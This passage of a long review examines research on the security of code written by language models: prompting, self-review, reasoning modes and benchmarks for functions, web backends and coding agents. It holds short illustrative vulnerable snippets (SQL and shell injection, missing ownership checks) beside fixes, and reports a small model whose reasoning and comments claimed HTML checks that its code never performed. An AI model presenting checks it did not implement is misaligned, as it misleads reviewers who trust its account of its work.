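| Asks for secure code that compiles and handles errors | 14 (23%) |
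| Three questions first, then the code | 4 (7%) |

The loss was much smaller with the other two prompts that asked for security, so the mention of security can't be the main cause. Elsayed and colleagues report that 82% of the chain-of-thought failures called functions that do not exist. They suggest that the model first states a correct principle, such as using a fresh nonce every time, and then invents a function to carry it out. Without the questions, it is more likely to reproduce a complete example it has seen.

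That explanation is plausible, but they may have misclassified some of the errors. They give `generate_nonce` as an example of a function that does not exist, yet their security-focused prompt tells the model to use it, and one of the programs that compiled does use it. Some of the failures may have come from calling real functions incorrectly, perhaps without importing them. That would be a smaller mistake than inventing a function, and easier to fix.

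The 60 programs per prompt also provide weaker evidence than 60 independent trials would. Elsayed and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the ten programs for the same model, method and prompt were probably very similar. For example, all ten programs that GPT-4o wrote for one of the methods with the security-focused prompt compiled. Each prompt therefore had closer to six independent trials than 60, and the reported p-value (*p* = 0.002) is too low.

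Four compiled programs are too few to show whether the questions made the code more secure. One of the four reused a nonce, although the prompt had just asked the model about generating nonces securely. It was the only case of nonce reuse among the 56 programs that compiled across all prompts.

A program that fails to compile is not a security risk, and a developer might fix many of these programs by giving the compiler's error messages back to the model. The result applies to a language with strict type rules and to libraries that the models handled poorly, and it may not hold for Python.

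### Reviewing the code after writing it

In RCI, the model reviews code it has already written, so it can point to a specific faulty line instead of having to anticipate the mistake in a plan.

In Bruni and colleagues' experiment, one round of RCI reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 25% for GPT-3.5, 50% for GPT-4o mini and 65% for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, the share of programs with the targeted weaknesses was about the same with RCI (3.86%) as with the chain-of-thought template (3.96%). But RCI reduced the average number of warnings of all kinds from 1.27 per program to 0.38, while the chain-of-thought template reduced it only to 1.11.

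Wang and colleagues found a similar difference across ten models. When a model reviewed its own code in the role of a security expert, the rate of injection flaws for clear requests fell from 31.3% to 14.6%, compared with 18.6% for chain-of-thought prompting. Mistakes in handling unusual conditions rose from 23.1% to 28.6%.

#### The cost in working code

Bruni and colleagues checked whether the code still worked on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with functional tests. They did this only for GPT-4o mini and four of the set-ups, which did not include the chain-of-thought template:

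| Set-up | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 86.8% | 95.1% |
| Security-aware developer | 86.7% | 94.5% |
| RCI | 76.7% | 94.5% |
| Security-aware developer, then RCI | 76.9% | 93.9% |

The model could still solve nearly all the problems in ten attempts, so it had not lost the ability, but a programmer who took the first answer would have got a broken program about 23% of the time instead of 13%. Telling the model that it was a security-aware developer barely reduced how often its code worked, and in the security test this removed the targeted weaknesses nearly as well as RCI.

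HumanEval may exaggerate how often RCI breaks working code. Its tasks involve little that an attacker could exploit, and neither scanner found any vulnerabilities in the answers. RCI therefore prompted the model to look for security flaws where there were probably none, and a model that reports a nonexistent flaw may break the program while trying to fix it. More of the changes would be useful on code with real flaws.

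Bruni and colleagues' results may also overstate RCI's benefit. They did not test whether the programs in their security experiment worked, so some vulnerabilities may have disappeared only because RCI broke or removed the code that contained them. *SoK* used CWEval, which tests both functionality and security, and found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote fewer working and secure programs with RCI (68) than with the plain prompt (72).

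RCI also needs two more requests per round, one for the critique and one for the rewrite. Bruni and colleagues built it into a chat program and found that it often delayed answers by more than ten seconds and made them too wordy. They thought it unsuitable for most everyday use.

### When repeated improvement makes code worse

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, seem to contradict the results for RCI. They took ten programs in C and Java that tools and experts had judged secure, and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, always starting from its previous version. No human intervened. Some prompts asked for speed, some for new features, some for better security, and some simply for better code. Static analysis tools and a manual review then looked for vulnerabilities in the 400 resulting versions:

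| Request | Vulnerabilities | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Speed or less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve this code" | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Shukla and colleagues report that the number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Since the original programs had no known vulnerabilities, that percentage must be relative to an early round. Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities at the start of the process and 6.2 in the last three rounds.

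Nine-tenths of the vulnerabilities came from requests that had nothing to do with security. In one case, the model was asked to make a program faster and removed a bounds check in the first round. By the tenth, the program was full of risky pointer arithmetic. These vulnerabilities show a risk of automated editing in general, but they are weak evidence about RCI. The relevant ones are the 38 that appeared when GPT-4o was asked to make secure code more secure. It replaced standard library calls with its own cryptography, added layers of validation that did not fit together, and used outdated methods. About a fifth of the 38 were mistakes in cryptography.

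The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results:

| | RCI in Bruni and colleagues' test | Repeated improvement in Shukla and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | A model's own Python code for risky tasks | C and Java programs checked for security |
| Request | List the security problems, then fix them | Make one kind of improvement |
| Rounds | One to three | Ten |
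| What counted | The expected weakness, if both scanners found it | Any weakness that a tool or reviewer found |

The starting code matters most, because a secure program can only stay the same or get worse. Suppose that each round of review repairs a share *r* of the flaws in a program and adds *a* new ones on average. If *v<sub>t</sub>* is the average number of flaws after round *t*, then

$$v_{t+1}=(1-r)\,v_t+a$$

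With *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.2, code that starts with 1.2 flaws per program goes to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5. Code that starts with none goes to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35. Both approach *a*/*r*, which is 0.4, so the same reviewer improves code that starts above that level and worsens code that starts below it.

Bruni and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini show the same pattern. The first round of RCI cut the average number of warnings from 1.27 to 0.38, but the second and third raised it slightly, to 0.40 and 0.42. The share of programs with the expected weakness fell from 3.86% to 3.17% in the second round and stayed there in the third. GPT-3.5 repaired less in its first round but was still improving in its third.

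The formula leaves out the growth of the program. Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerabilities increased by about 14% for every 10% increase in complexity, and most of their prompts asked for changes that tend to make a program more complex. In their experiment, the number of vulnerabilities was still rising in the last rounds, when, according to the formula, it should have leveled off. But the prompts that asked for better security produced a net improvement in 27% of rounds, mainly the first three. They recommend checking the code with static analysis tools after each round and having a person review it after at most three rounds.

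## What built-in reasoning does to the security of code

A model with built-in reasoning can draft, review and correct a program before the user sees any code, much as in RCI but within a single request. *SecReason* (2026) found that such models do draft code early in their reasoning, so they have something to review. Comparisons between different models, such as OpenAI's older and newer ones, can't easily show whether this makes the final program safer, because the rest of their training differs too. Comparing the same model with its reasoning on and off is more informative.

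### One Claude model in three modes

Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on GenIaC-SecBench, a benchmark of 60 simple and 40 complex infrastructure-as-code tasks. Infrastructure as code means files that describe the servers, storage and network rules a company wants, which a cloud provider then sets up exactly as written. Claude attempted each task once in its standard mode, once with an added instruction to reason step by step, and once with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for built-in reasoning.

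Three scanners then looked for insecure settings. Shaw's main measure, vulnerability density, is the total number of warnings divided by the number of resources in the file. A resource is one item, such as a server or a storage bucket. The file below, written for illustration, has two:

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "acme-reports"
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "reports" {
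  bucket                  = aws_s3_bucket.reports.id
  block_public_acls       = true
  block_public_policy     = true
  ignore_public_acls      = true
  restrict_public_buckets = true
}
```

The first block creates a storage bucket, and the second stops the public from reading it. Suppose the scanners raise four warnings about the bucket alone, and adding the second block removes one of them. The density falls from 4 warnings per resource to 1.5, because the second block also counts as a resource. A single repair can therefore look like a much bigger improvement than it is.

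The table gives the change in average density, with p-values in brackets:

| Change of mode | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: standard to prompted steps | −1.3% (0.238) | −4.8% (0.751) |
| Claude: standard to extended thinking | −13.2% (0.012) | −14.2% (0.176) |
| Claude: prompted steps to extended thinking | −12.0% (0.0013) | −16.9% (0.209) |
| GPT-5: standard to high effort | −10.2% (0.153) | +2.0% (0.701) |

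Shaw concludes that built-in reasoning makes code modestly more secure and that prompting for step-by-step reasoning is no substitute. The step-by-step instruction didn't mention security, so this test isolates the effect of the steps better than most of the prompt studies do. But the same prompt also told Claude to return only a code block, so Claude may have written few steps or none.

The result for extended thinking has problems too. Anthropic's service requires a temperature of 1.0 when thinking is on, while the other two modes ran at 0.2, so temperature could explain some of the difference. Claude also did very little thinking, with a median of 29 reasoning tokens (about twenty words) on simple tasks, against a median output of 886 tokens. The median density was only slightly lower with thinking, at 3.83 compared with 4.00 in standard mode, so much of the 13% difference must come from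 files with unusually many warnings per resource.

Whether the differences between the three Claude modes are significant depends on how many comparisons the correction covers. Shaw also compared all 66 pairs of the study's 12 set-ups and, after correcting for that number, found no significant difference between the modes. That standard is strict for someone interested only in reasoning. Applying the same correction to just the eight comparisons in the table would leave one significant result, between prompted steps and extended thinking on simple tasks.

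Prompted steps did better than standard Claude in another of Shaw's analyses, a statistical model of warnings per resource, with a relative rate of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.99). This probably reflects the complex tasks, where the average density was 1.90 with prompted steps and 4.38 without, although the medians were nearly equal. Prompted steps and thinking also had nearly the same raw counts. The two scanners that rate severity gave 2,730 warnings of low severity or higher with prompted steps, 2,731 with thinking and 3,061 in standard mode. So the claim that prompted steps have no measurable benefit is too strong, and the evidence that thinking beats them is weak.

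The GPT-5 comparison adds little evidence about the effect of built-in reasoning. Shaw lists plain GPT-5 as a model without reasoning, but it reasons by default, so the comparison is probably between two levels of reasoning effort.

#### Claude and the other models against people

Shaw also scanned 634 files that people had written. Standard Claude's average density of warnings per resource was 4.6 times that of the human files on simple tasks, but only 1.6 times on complex tasks. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from file size. Human files with a single resource averaged 4.51 warnings per resource, and those with twenty or more averaged 1.10. Shaw therefore compared files of similar size and found that all 12 set-ups had 3.2 to 3.9 times the human density, with or without reasoning. At a ratio of 3.5, density would have to fall by about 71% to match the human files, but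 extended thinking reduced it by 13%.

But the human files were not written for the same tasks. Also, 52 of the 100 tasks explicitly request something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote login. An outside researcher, Lokesh Chauhan, noticed this after the first version of the paper described the tasks as purely functional. With those tasks excluded, the models' density was still 2.4 to 4.2 times that of the human files. The comparison between the three Claude modes remains fair because they were given identical tasks. But 43 of the 60 simple tasks requested an insecure setting, and reasoning can't prevent the resulting warning unless the model ignores the user's request.

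Shaw's data don't support the view that better coders write less secure code, but they are too limited to count as evidence against it. Across the 12 set-ups, the share of files that satisfied the cloud provider's format rules had almost no correlation with vulnerability density (*r* = 0.158, *p* = 0.625). With only 12 data points, however, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.67. The stronger models also had similar shares of valid files, between 27% and 35%, which makes any correlation among them hard to detect.

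### Failed patches in A.S.E.

Lian and colleagues, by contrast, report that built-in reasoning, which they call "slow thinking", tends to lower security, perhaps because it leads to more complex code.

The A.S.E. benchmark starts from 40 open-source web projects, each with a publicly recorded vulnerability and a known fix. It removes the vulnerable code and adds 80 variants of the projects, made by renaming and rearranging code, for 120 tasks in total. The model receives the file with the gap, a description of what the missing code should do, and related files from the project. Each model attempts every task three times, or 360 runs per model.

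The answer has to be a patch, a precise description of which lines to remove and which to add. This one, written for illustration, repairs an SQL injection:

```diff
--- a/search.py
+++ b/search.py
@@ -12,4 +12,4 @@
 def find_posts(db, word):
-    sql = "SELECT * FROM posts WHERE title LIKE '%" + word + "%'"
-    rows = db.execute(sql).fetchall()
+    sql = "SELECT * FROM posts WHERE title LIKE ?"
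+    rows = db.execute(sql, ["%" + word + "%"]).fetchall()
     return rows
```

The `@@` line means that four lines of the old file, starting at line 12, become four lines of the new one. If the model miscounts the lines or misquotes an old one, the tool rejects the whole patch, however good the new code is.

The quality score is the share of runs in which the patch applies and the resulting code passes basic checks. The security score is the share in which the scanner then raises fewer warnings than it did on the original vulnerable code. Both are shares of all runs, so a rejected patch also counts as a failure on security, which explains o3's near-zero security score. o3 scored 0.36 on both measures, or about one usable answer in 360 runs.

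A fairer test of reasoning looks at usable answers separately. The table does this for every pair of models with and without thinking, on the assumption that only usable answers can count as secure. The first three columns of figures are shares of all runs:

| Model | Secure | Usable but insecure | Unusable | Secure share of usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.7% | 44.9% | 8.4% | 51% |
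| – with thinking | 44.7% | 45.2% | 10.2% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.8% | 57.6% | 7.6% | 38% |
| – with thinking | 34.1% | 42.7% | 23.2% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.0% | 53.9% | 14.2% | 37% |
| – with thinking | 30.7% | 49.1% | 20.2% | 38% |
| Qwen3 235B, first version | 3.3% | 3.9% | 92.7% | 46% |
| – with thinking | 9.4% | 6.2% | 84.4% | 60% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 48.0% | 34.1% | 17.9% | 59% |
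| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 24.5% | 22.4% | 53.1% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 45.5% | 27.4% | 27.1% | 62% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 31.9% | 24.4% | 43.8% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 32.1% | 17.1% | 50.8% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 33.6% | 10.9% | 55.6% | 76% |

Thinking made more answers unusable in six of the seven pairs. The exception was the first version of Qwen3 235B, which rarely gave a usable answer in either mode. Among the usable answers, security rose with thinking in four pairs and fell in three. Lian and colleagues emphasise Claude Sonnet 4 because it did worse on every score with thinking. But its security score fell by only 0.68 points, or two or three runs out of 360, while its quality score fell from 92.37 to 76.81. Of the 6.2 points it lost in the overall ranking, 0.4 came from security, 1.1 from less consistent results and 4.7 from unusable answers.

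Lian and colleagues print one of those unusable answers, from a task to write a database search. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking wrote a safe query much like the one in the patch above, but gave the wrong position in the file, so the patch failed. DeepSeek V3's patch applied cleanly but pasted the user's text straight into the query. The safe answer scored zero for both quality and security, while the vulnerable one got full marks for quality.

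Results from the two larger pairs of Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking models fit the claim that reasoning harms security. However, the two models in each pair were trained separately, so something other than reasoning could be responsible. Claude's security scores alone don't support the claim. The drop in usable patches is a real problem for anyone who works this way, but it is separate from security.

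### OpenAI's lead in Veracode's tests

Veracode's October 2025 update credits reasoning with a clear improvement in security, but only at OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 50% of the 80 tasks, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (51%), and Google, xAI and Alibaba models stayed between 50% and 59%. These are the results for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Reasons first | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 72% |
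| GPT-5 | Yes | 70% |
| GPT-5 nano | Yes | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open weights) | Yes | 65% |
| o4-mini, high effort | Yes | 59% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b (open weights) | Yes | 57% |
| GPT-5-chat | No | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | No | 52% |

Veracode takes the contrast between GPT-5 and GPT-5-chat as a strong sign that reasoning made the difference, but the rest of the table weakens that interpretation. If reasoning alone made code safer, other reasoning models should have benefited too. The older reasoning model o4-mini did no better than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, and raising o4-mini's reasoning effort changed nothing. Reasoning models from Google and xAI didn't stand out either.

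Veracode offers two more specific explanations. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on security problems, since it publishes the model's results in hacking competitions, or it may have shown the model examples of good reasoning about security. If either is right, what a model learns to reason about matters more than whether it reasons. Both are guesses, because Veracode has no inside knowledge of OpenAI's training.

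GPT-5 passed 56 of the 80 tasks. Even if it passed all 40 on SQL injection and weak cryptography, it must have passed at least 16 of the other 40, which cover cross-site scripting and log injection. The average model in Veracode's first report passed about five of those. These two flaws are hard to avoid because a single function doesn't show whether its input comes from an attacker. A model can still clean the input as a precaution, and GPT-5 evidently did so more often than other models.

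Later updates have not shown a general rise. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) still put the average at about 55%, after the release of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6. In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gave averages of 56% for reasoning models and 51% for the others. That five-point difference equals four tasks out of 80, and the two groups also differ in age, maker and size. The averages may also cover different sets of models, because the overall average of 56% is higher than the averages for both coding specialists and general-purpose models.

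Veracode's July announcement recommends several of the company's products by name, and the company profits from the message that nobody should trust generated code without scanning it. The reasoning models' small lead is less obviously useful to Veracode, so there is less reason to suspect bias in that finding.

### Teaching a model to reason about security

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, start from the observation that reasoning models can reason about security but often don't unless someone asks. When they asked the open-weight model QwQ 32B for a function that welcomes a user by name on a web page, it thought only about getting the greeting right. The result was open to cross-site scripting. With a reminder to write secure code, the model did reason about security, but only removed spaces around the name. After their training, it identified the danger and neutralised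 any code in the name. In Python, the last two answers come down to this:

```python
import html

def welcome_with_reminder(username):
    return f"Welcome {username.strip()}"

def welcome_after_training(username):
    return f"Welcome {html.escape(username)}"
```

The training has three stages. First, a language model searches a large public set of coding exercises for those where a solution could contain a weakness, which yielded 1,327 exercises, all in Python. Second, a teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solves each one under a detailed prompt. The prompt tells it to list the CWEs that might apply, draft the code, check the draft against the list and revise it. Third, the researchers fine-tune the target model on the teacher's reasoning and solutions, but leave out the detailed prompt. For an exercise *I*, with reasoning *r* and solution *s*:

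$$\text{teacher: } (I,\ \text{security prompt})\rightarrow (r,s)\qquad\qquad \text{target model: } I\rightarrow (r,s)$$

The target model thus learns to produce reasoning about security in response to an ordinary request. The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters.

After training, QwQ's func-sec@1 on CWEval rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. Across four models, the average gain was 9.3 points, and the secure share of working programs rose by 23.1 points. These models predate CWEval's publication, so memorised answers can't explain the results. All four models improved on CWEval's tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript, even though they were trained only on Python. When QwQ was trained only on injection exercises, it still wrote more secure code on tasks about memory errors.

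On BaxBench, which requires whole server programs, the gain was much smaller. QwQ rose from 18.4% to 22.0%, and only after extra training on the benchmark's unusual format. Across the four models, the secure share of working programs rose by 23.3 points but func-sec@1 rose by only 2.3, so the models probably wrote less working code. For example, if 30 of 100 programs had worked at first and half of those had been secure, gains of that size would leave about 24 working. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a small loss of function. On ordinary programming problems, the effect ranged from a 6.8% fall to a 2% rise.

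#### A prompt that does nearly as well

Wang and colleagues also gave the teacher's detailed prompt to the original QwQ, without further training. Its func-sec@1 on CWEval was only 1.5 points lower than the trained model's. Most of the gain therefore came from the prompt's procedure for finding weaknesses, and a prompt that lays out such a procedure can almost completely replace this training. The training mainly spares users from having to know the procedure and include it in every request.

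This fits the results for mitigation-aware prompts, where concrete security advice reduced the number of findings and plain step-by-step instructions did little. QwQ reasons with or without the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a prompt can replace built-in reasoning.

When the prompt named the exact CWE each task would test, the original QwQ wrote more secure code than with any other prompt. But a model trained on reasoning produced under that prompt did much worse than one trained on the standard material. The reasoning treated the weakness as a given requirement, so training on it gave the model no practice at finding weaknesses.

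### Reasoning that mentions a check the code lacks

After the SecPI training, nearly all of QwQ's reasoning contained security terms, and the model judge rated its quality higher. The training improved both the reasoning and the security of the code, so this doesn't prove that better reasoning made the code safer. Other studies have looked more directly at whether code follows the reasoning that precedes it.

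Built-in reasoning sometimes clearly makes code more secure. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) describes a task in which a program had to handle both supported and secure algorithms. Without thinking, Qwen3 8B mixed up the two groups and allowed insecure algorithms. With thinking, it first spelled out the requirements, then made a separate list for each group and rejected any algorithm not on the secure list. That program passed all its tests. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate how thinking can help.

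*SecReason* reports that 13.2% to 35.6% of the working programs on CWEval were insecure, depending on the model. Among these insecure programs, 16.7% to 66.7% had security terms in their reasoning. Of the programs whose reasoning mentioned security, 5.4% to 61.1% still failed the security tests, so a mention doesn't guarantee secure code. The figures don't show whether a mention helps, because that would require each model's failure rate for programs whose reasoning didn't mention security.

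*Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, but with much smaller models. It used four open-weight code models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. The models wrote C++ functions from sections of real requirements documents, with three to six steps of reasoning before each function. The study used two prompts, one simply for C++ code and the other for secure, defensive code.

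The security prompt raised the share of reasoning steps about topics such as validation and memory from 7.1% to 18.1%. The increase was about as large for requirements unrelated to security, so the models seem to have become more cautious in general instead of thinking about the risks of the task.

An automatic test then searched each function for a check, such as a comparison with a limit or a test for missing data:

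| | Reasoning mentions a check | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 33.5% have one | 12.9% have one |
| Security prompt | 49.9% have one | 16.7% have one |

A mention therefore does carry information, since functions with one were about three times as likely to contain a check. But half of them had no recognisable check even with the security prompt, and two-thirds had none with the general one. In one case, a model planned to parse the HTML of a web page, confirm that it was well formed and scan it for harmful content. The code amounted to something like this:

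```cpp
bool isValidHtml(const std::string& html) {
    // Parse the HTML and check that it is well formed.
    // Scan for harmful content.
    return true;
}
```

The function accepts every page. A reviewer who read the reasoning and skimmed the comments could easily believe that it checks them.

These models are far weaker than the ones most developers use. More than a quarter of their functions were empty or placeholders, and few of the resulting files compiled. The test for checks was also crude, since it could miss an unusual check or count one unrelated to the reasoning, and nobody verified its results by hand. The models wrote this reasoning because the prompt required it. One of the four also has built-in reasoning, but Mahmud and colleagues didn't analyse it. The size of the mismatch may therefore differ in large reasoning models, although the results from *SecReason* suggest that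 it occurs in them too.

### Reasoning that uses up the output limit

In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured how often models use up their output limit on reasoning and return no code. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on several coding benchmarks, with an output limit of about 32,000 tokens.

The larger Qwen3 models almost never ran out of tokens on short, simple functions, but NVIDIA's OpenReasoning 7B did so on 27.7% of them. On competitive programming problems, several models reached the limit on more than half of the tasks. The main cause was looping, as the model was stuck repeating the same text in 94% of the failed runs. Nearly all the runs that used over 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer were free of loops, so long reasoning was not a problem in itself.

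Reasoning can stop a model from reaching an answer, and only some models gained enough from it to justify that risk. It raised Qwen3 32B's share of solved problems by 25 and 30 percentage points on two sets of hard problems. Models that often failed to answer with reasoning on did about as well, or better, when the researchers turned reasoning off, simply because they then always answered.

Telling models to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens had little effect on most of them. Cutting the reasoning off at a fixed point and making the model answer worked better, and raised the average score of NVIDIA's code-reasoning model by almost 20 points. Users can do this with open-weight models but often can't with closed ones, because it requires control over how the model generates text.

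Twist and colleagues tested only whether the code worked. In A.S.E., Lian and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens per answer, and overlong reasoning might explain some of the thinking models' unusable answers. But they recorded only whether a patch failed to apply or failed the later checks, so their figures can't show how many models ran out of tokens.

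## Whether the results hold for whole applications and coding agents

Most of the evidence on reasoning, prompting and model versions comes from single functions. Developers now also ask for complete applications, often from a coding agent, a model that can edit a project's files and run commands. An agent can compile and test its code before handing it over, so it should deliver fewer broken programs. But an application has more places for a mistake, and some flaws involve several files. These two files, written for illustration, belong to a web shop:

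```python
# invoices.py
def load_invoice(invoice_id):
    return database.get("invoices", invoice_id)

# pages.py
@app.get("/invoices/<invoice_id>")
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    require_login()
    return load_invoice(invoice_id)
```

The page checks that the visitor has logged in, and `load_invoice` returns the requested invoice. But neither checks that the invoice belongs to the visitor, so any customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number in the URL. Testing `load_invoice` alone can't show whether it is secure, because that depends on the code that calls it.

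### Complete web backends

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications, such as a forum and a PDF converter, with 14 frameworks across six programming languages. Functional tests send ordinary requests to the running backend, and then exploits written by security experts attack it. The exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs written by the models of early 2025.

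Writing the tests for one application took about three hours. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) automated most of that work. GPT-5 invents an application and writes its tests and exploits, and several models write trial solutions for checking those tests and exploits. The system keeps an exploit only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired one. Each new application costs less than $4 to make, and the researchers made 40.

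Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model they tested on the new applications:

| Applications | Endpoints each | Weaknesses tested each | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BaxBench* (28) | 1.9 | 3.3 | 81% | 60% |
| New, easy (10) | 1 | 1.6 | 81% | 36% |
| New, medium (20) | 3 | 2.7 | 84% | 40% |
| New, hard (10) | 5 | 3.5 | 83% | 25% |

An endpoint is an address where the backend accepts one kind of request. More endpoints did not make the programs less likely to work, but working programs were secure less often on the hard applications (30%) than on the easy ones (44%).

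The drop from the original applications to the new ones is partly due to stricter exploits. When von Arx and colleagues wrote new exploits for the original 28 applications and ran them on the same programs, the share of Sonnet's programs that both worked and were secure fell from 60% to 44%. They checked all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one unsound, so the original exploits had missed many real flaws.

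The ranking also depended on how the exploits were made. On the same programs, exploits made using trial solutions in Python put Sonnet ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, 44% to 43%, while those made using trial solutions in Go put Gemini ahead, 52% to 48%.

For the trial solutions, the researchers picked the highest-ranked models on the *BaxBench* leaderboard, at most one per company. These were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Coder 480B. The last two have open weights, so the leaderboard's top models were not all closed in late 2025.

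### Single functions inside real projects

Two benchmarks from early 2026 still test one function at a time, but draw their tasks from real software. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, built 98 cases from past vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal code, which is less likely to have been in models' training data. A model has to write a function or repair a vulnerable one, with or without a hint about security. If the result fails the functional tests, the model receives the error messages and can try again up to three times. Security tests follow the functional tests. A panel of language models votes on cases that tests can't decide, such as weak encryption.

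One case shows why a benchmark needs several attacks for one weakness. The function measures how quickly another computer responds, by running the `ping` command. In Python, the vulnerable version comes down to this:

```python
command = f"ping -c '{count}' '{host}'"
subprocess.run(["bash", "-c", command])
```

The single quotes around the host name stop most attacks. If someone enters `127.0.0.1; touch /tmp/x`, the shell treats the whole text as one strange host name. But a single quote in the input ends the quotation early, and the shell runs what follows as a command. Of the first eight attacks in the published tests, seven use other characters, such as semicolons and pipes, and should all fail against this code. A benchmark with only those seven would call it secure. The safe version uses no shell at all:

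```python
subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", str(count), "--", host])
```

Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark but do not report models' scores, which Alibaba publishes on a separate website. The overall score combines results for writing and repairing code, and it weights a critical flaw four times as heavily as a medium one. Readers therefore could not tell from it how many programs worked and how many of those were secure.

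*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports very low rates of code that is both working and secure. The benchmark has 105 functions from 30 open-source Java projects. Each function originally had a weakness that CodeQL found and experts confirmed. Models rewrite the function from a description that doesn't mention security. The project's own tests check whether the code works, CodeQL scans it, and language models assess whether any warnings are real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working code most often, at 16%. All five models scored below 6% for code that was both working and secure. That is at most six functions per model, which is too few to rank the models.

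Much of the failure to write working code came from the standard prompt, which included the function's description and an example of the expected format but no code from the project, so the model had to guess which classes and helper functions existed. Adding related code from the project produced more working functions but hardly improved security. Security was poor partly because 56% of the tasks involve log injection, which nearly every model also fails to prevent on CWEval.

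### Agents rebuilding code that once had a flaw

The most detailed evidence on agents comes from Wu, Ge and colleagues' *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026). They started from 150 vulnerabilities, 115 of them publicly recorded and 35 in Java applications that security experts based on flaws at their own companies. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, 450 in total, by removing the affected functions, the files containing them, or a larger part of the project, usually up to 8,000 lines.

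The agent receives the rest of the project and a description of what the missing code should do. The description never mentions security. The agent can build and run the project but has no internet access. Hidden tests then check the result, with an average of 11 tests for function and 7 for security. The original, vulnerable code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and the repaired code passes both. To rule out tests that only search for certain words, the researchers also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed.

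Each agent tried every task once:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 25% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18% |

Kimi K3 was the strongest model on function but the weakest on security. It completed one more task than Claude Fable 5 but completed 39 fewer securely. At the other end of the functional ranking, DeepSeek V4 Pro broke far more programs than GLM-5.3, but the same share of each model's working programs was secure.

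The top two models are both closed, and their scores differ by only two tasks. GLM-5.3, from an open-weight family, secured 15 fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score has a margin of error of at least 4 points, so this is weak evidence that closed models lead. The six models include none from Google and none of the current flagships from the three big American developers (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4).

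Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave the model an advantage, since it ranked in the middle.

#### The size of the task

GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of 13 points between working and secure code on CWEval, and it has one of 64 points here. Larger tasks can't explain that, as the averages for the six models show:

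| Removed code | Median lines | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 94 | 93% | 22% |
| Whole files | 480 | 88% | 19% |
| Larger part of the project | 2,480 | 80% | 23% |

Agents broke more programs as the tasks grew, but their security was about as poor when they had to fill in only a few functions as on larger tasks. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 20.0% on functions to 30.7% on the largest tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and slightly for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, although they write that it was flat or rose with size for every model. They suggest that an agent filling a hole in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure, which led to the flaw in the first place, while an agent designing a whole module can choose a safer one.

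The low scores are more likely due to the choice of vulnerabilities and the number of attacks. Every task recreates a situation in which real developers made a mistake. For the public vulnerabilities, the researchers also favoured large projects and complicated fixes. The 25% figure therefore doesn't estimate how secure code would be in everyday use.

### Security rules missing from the description

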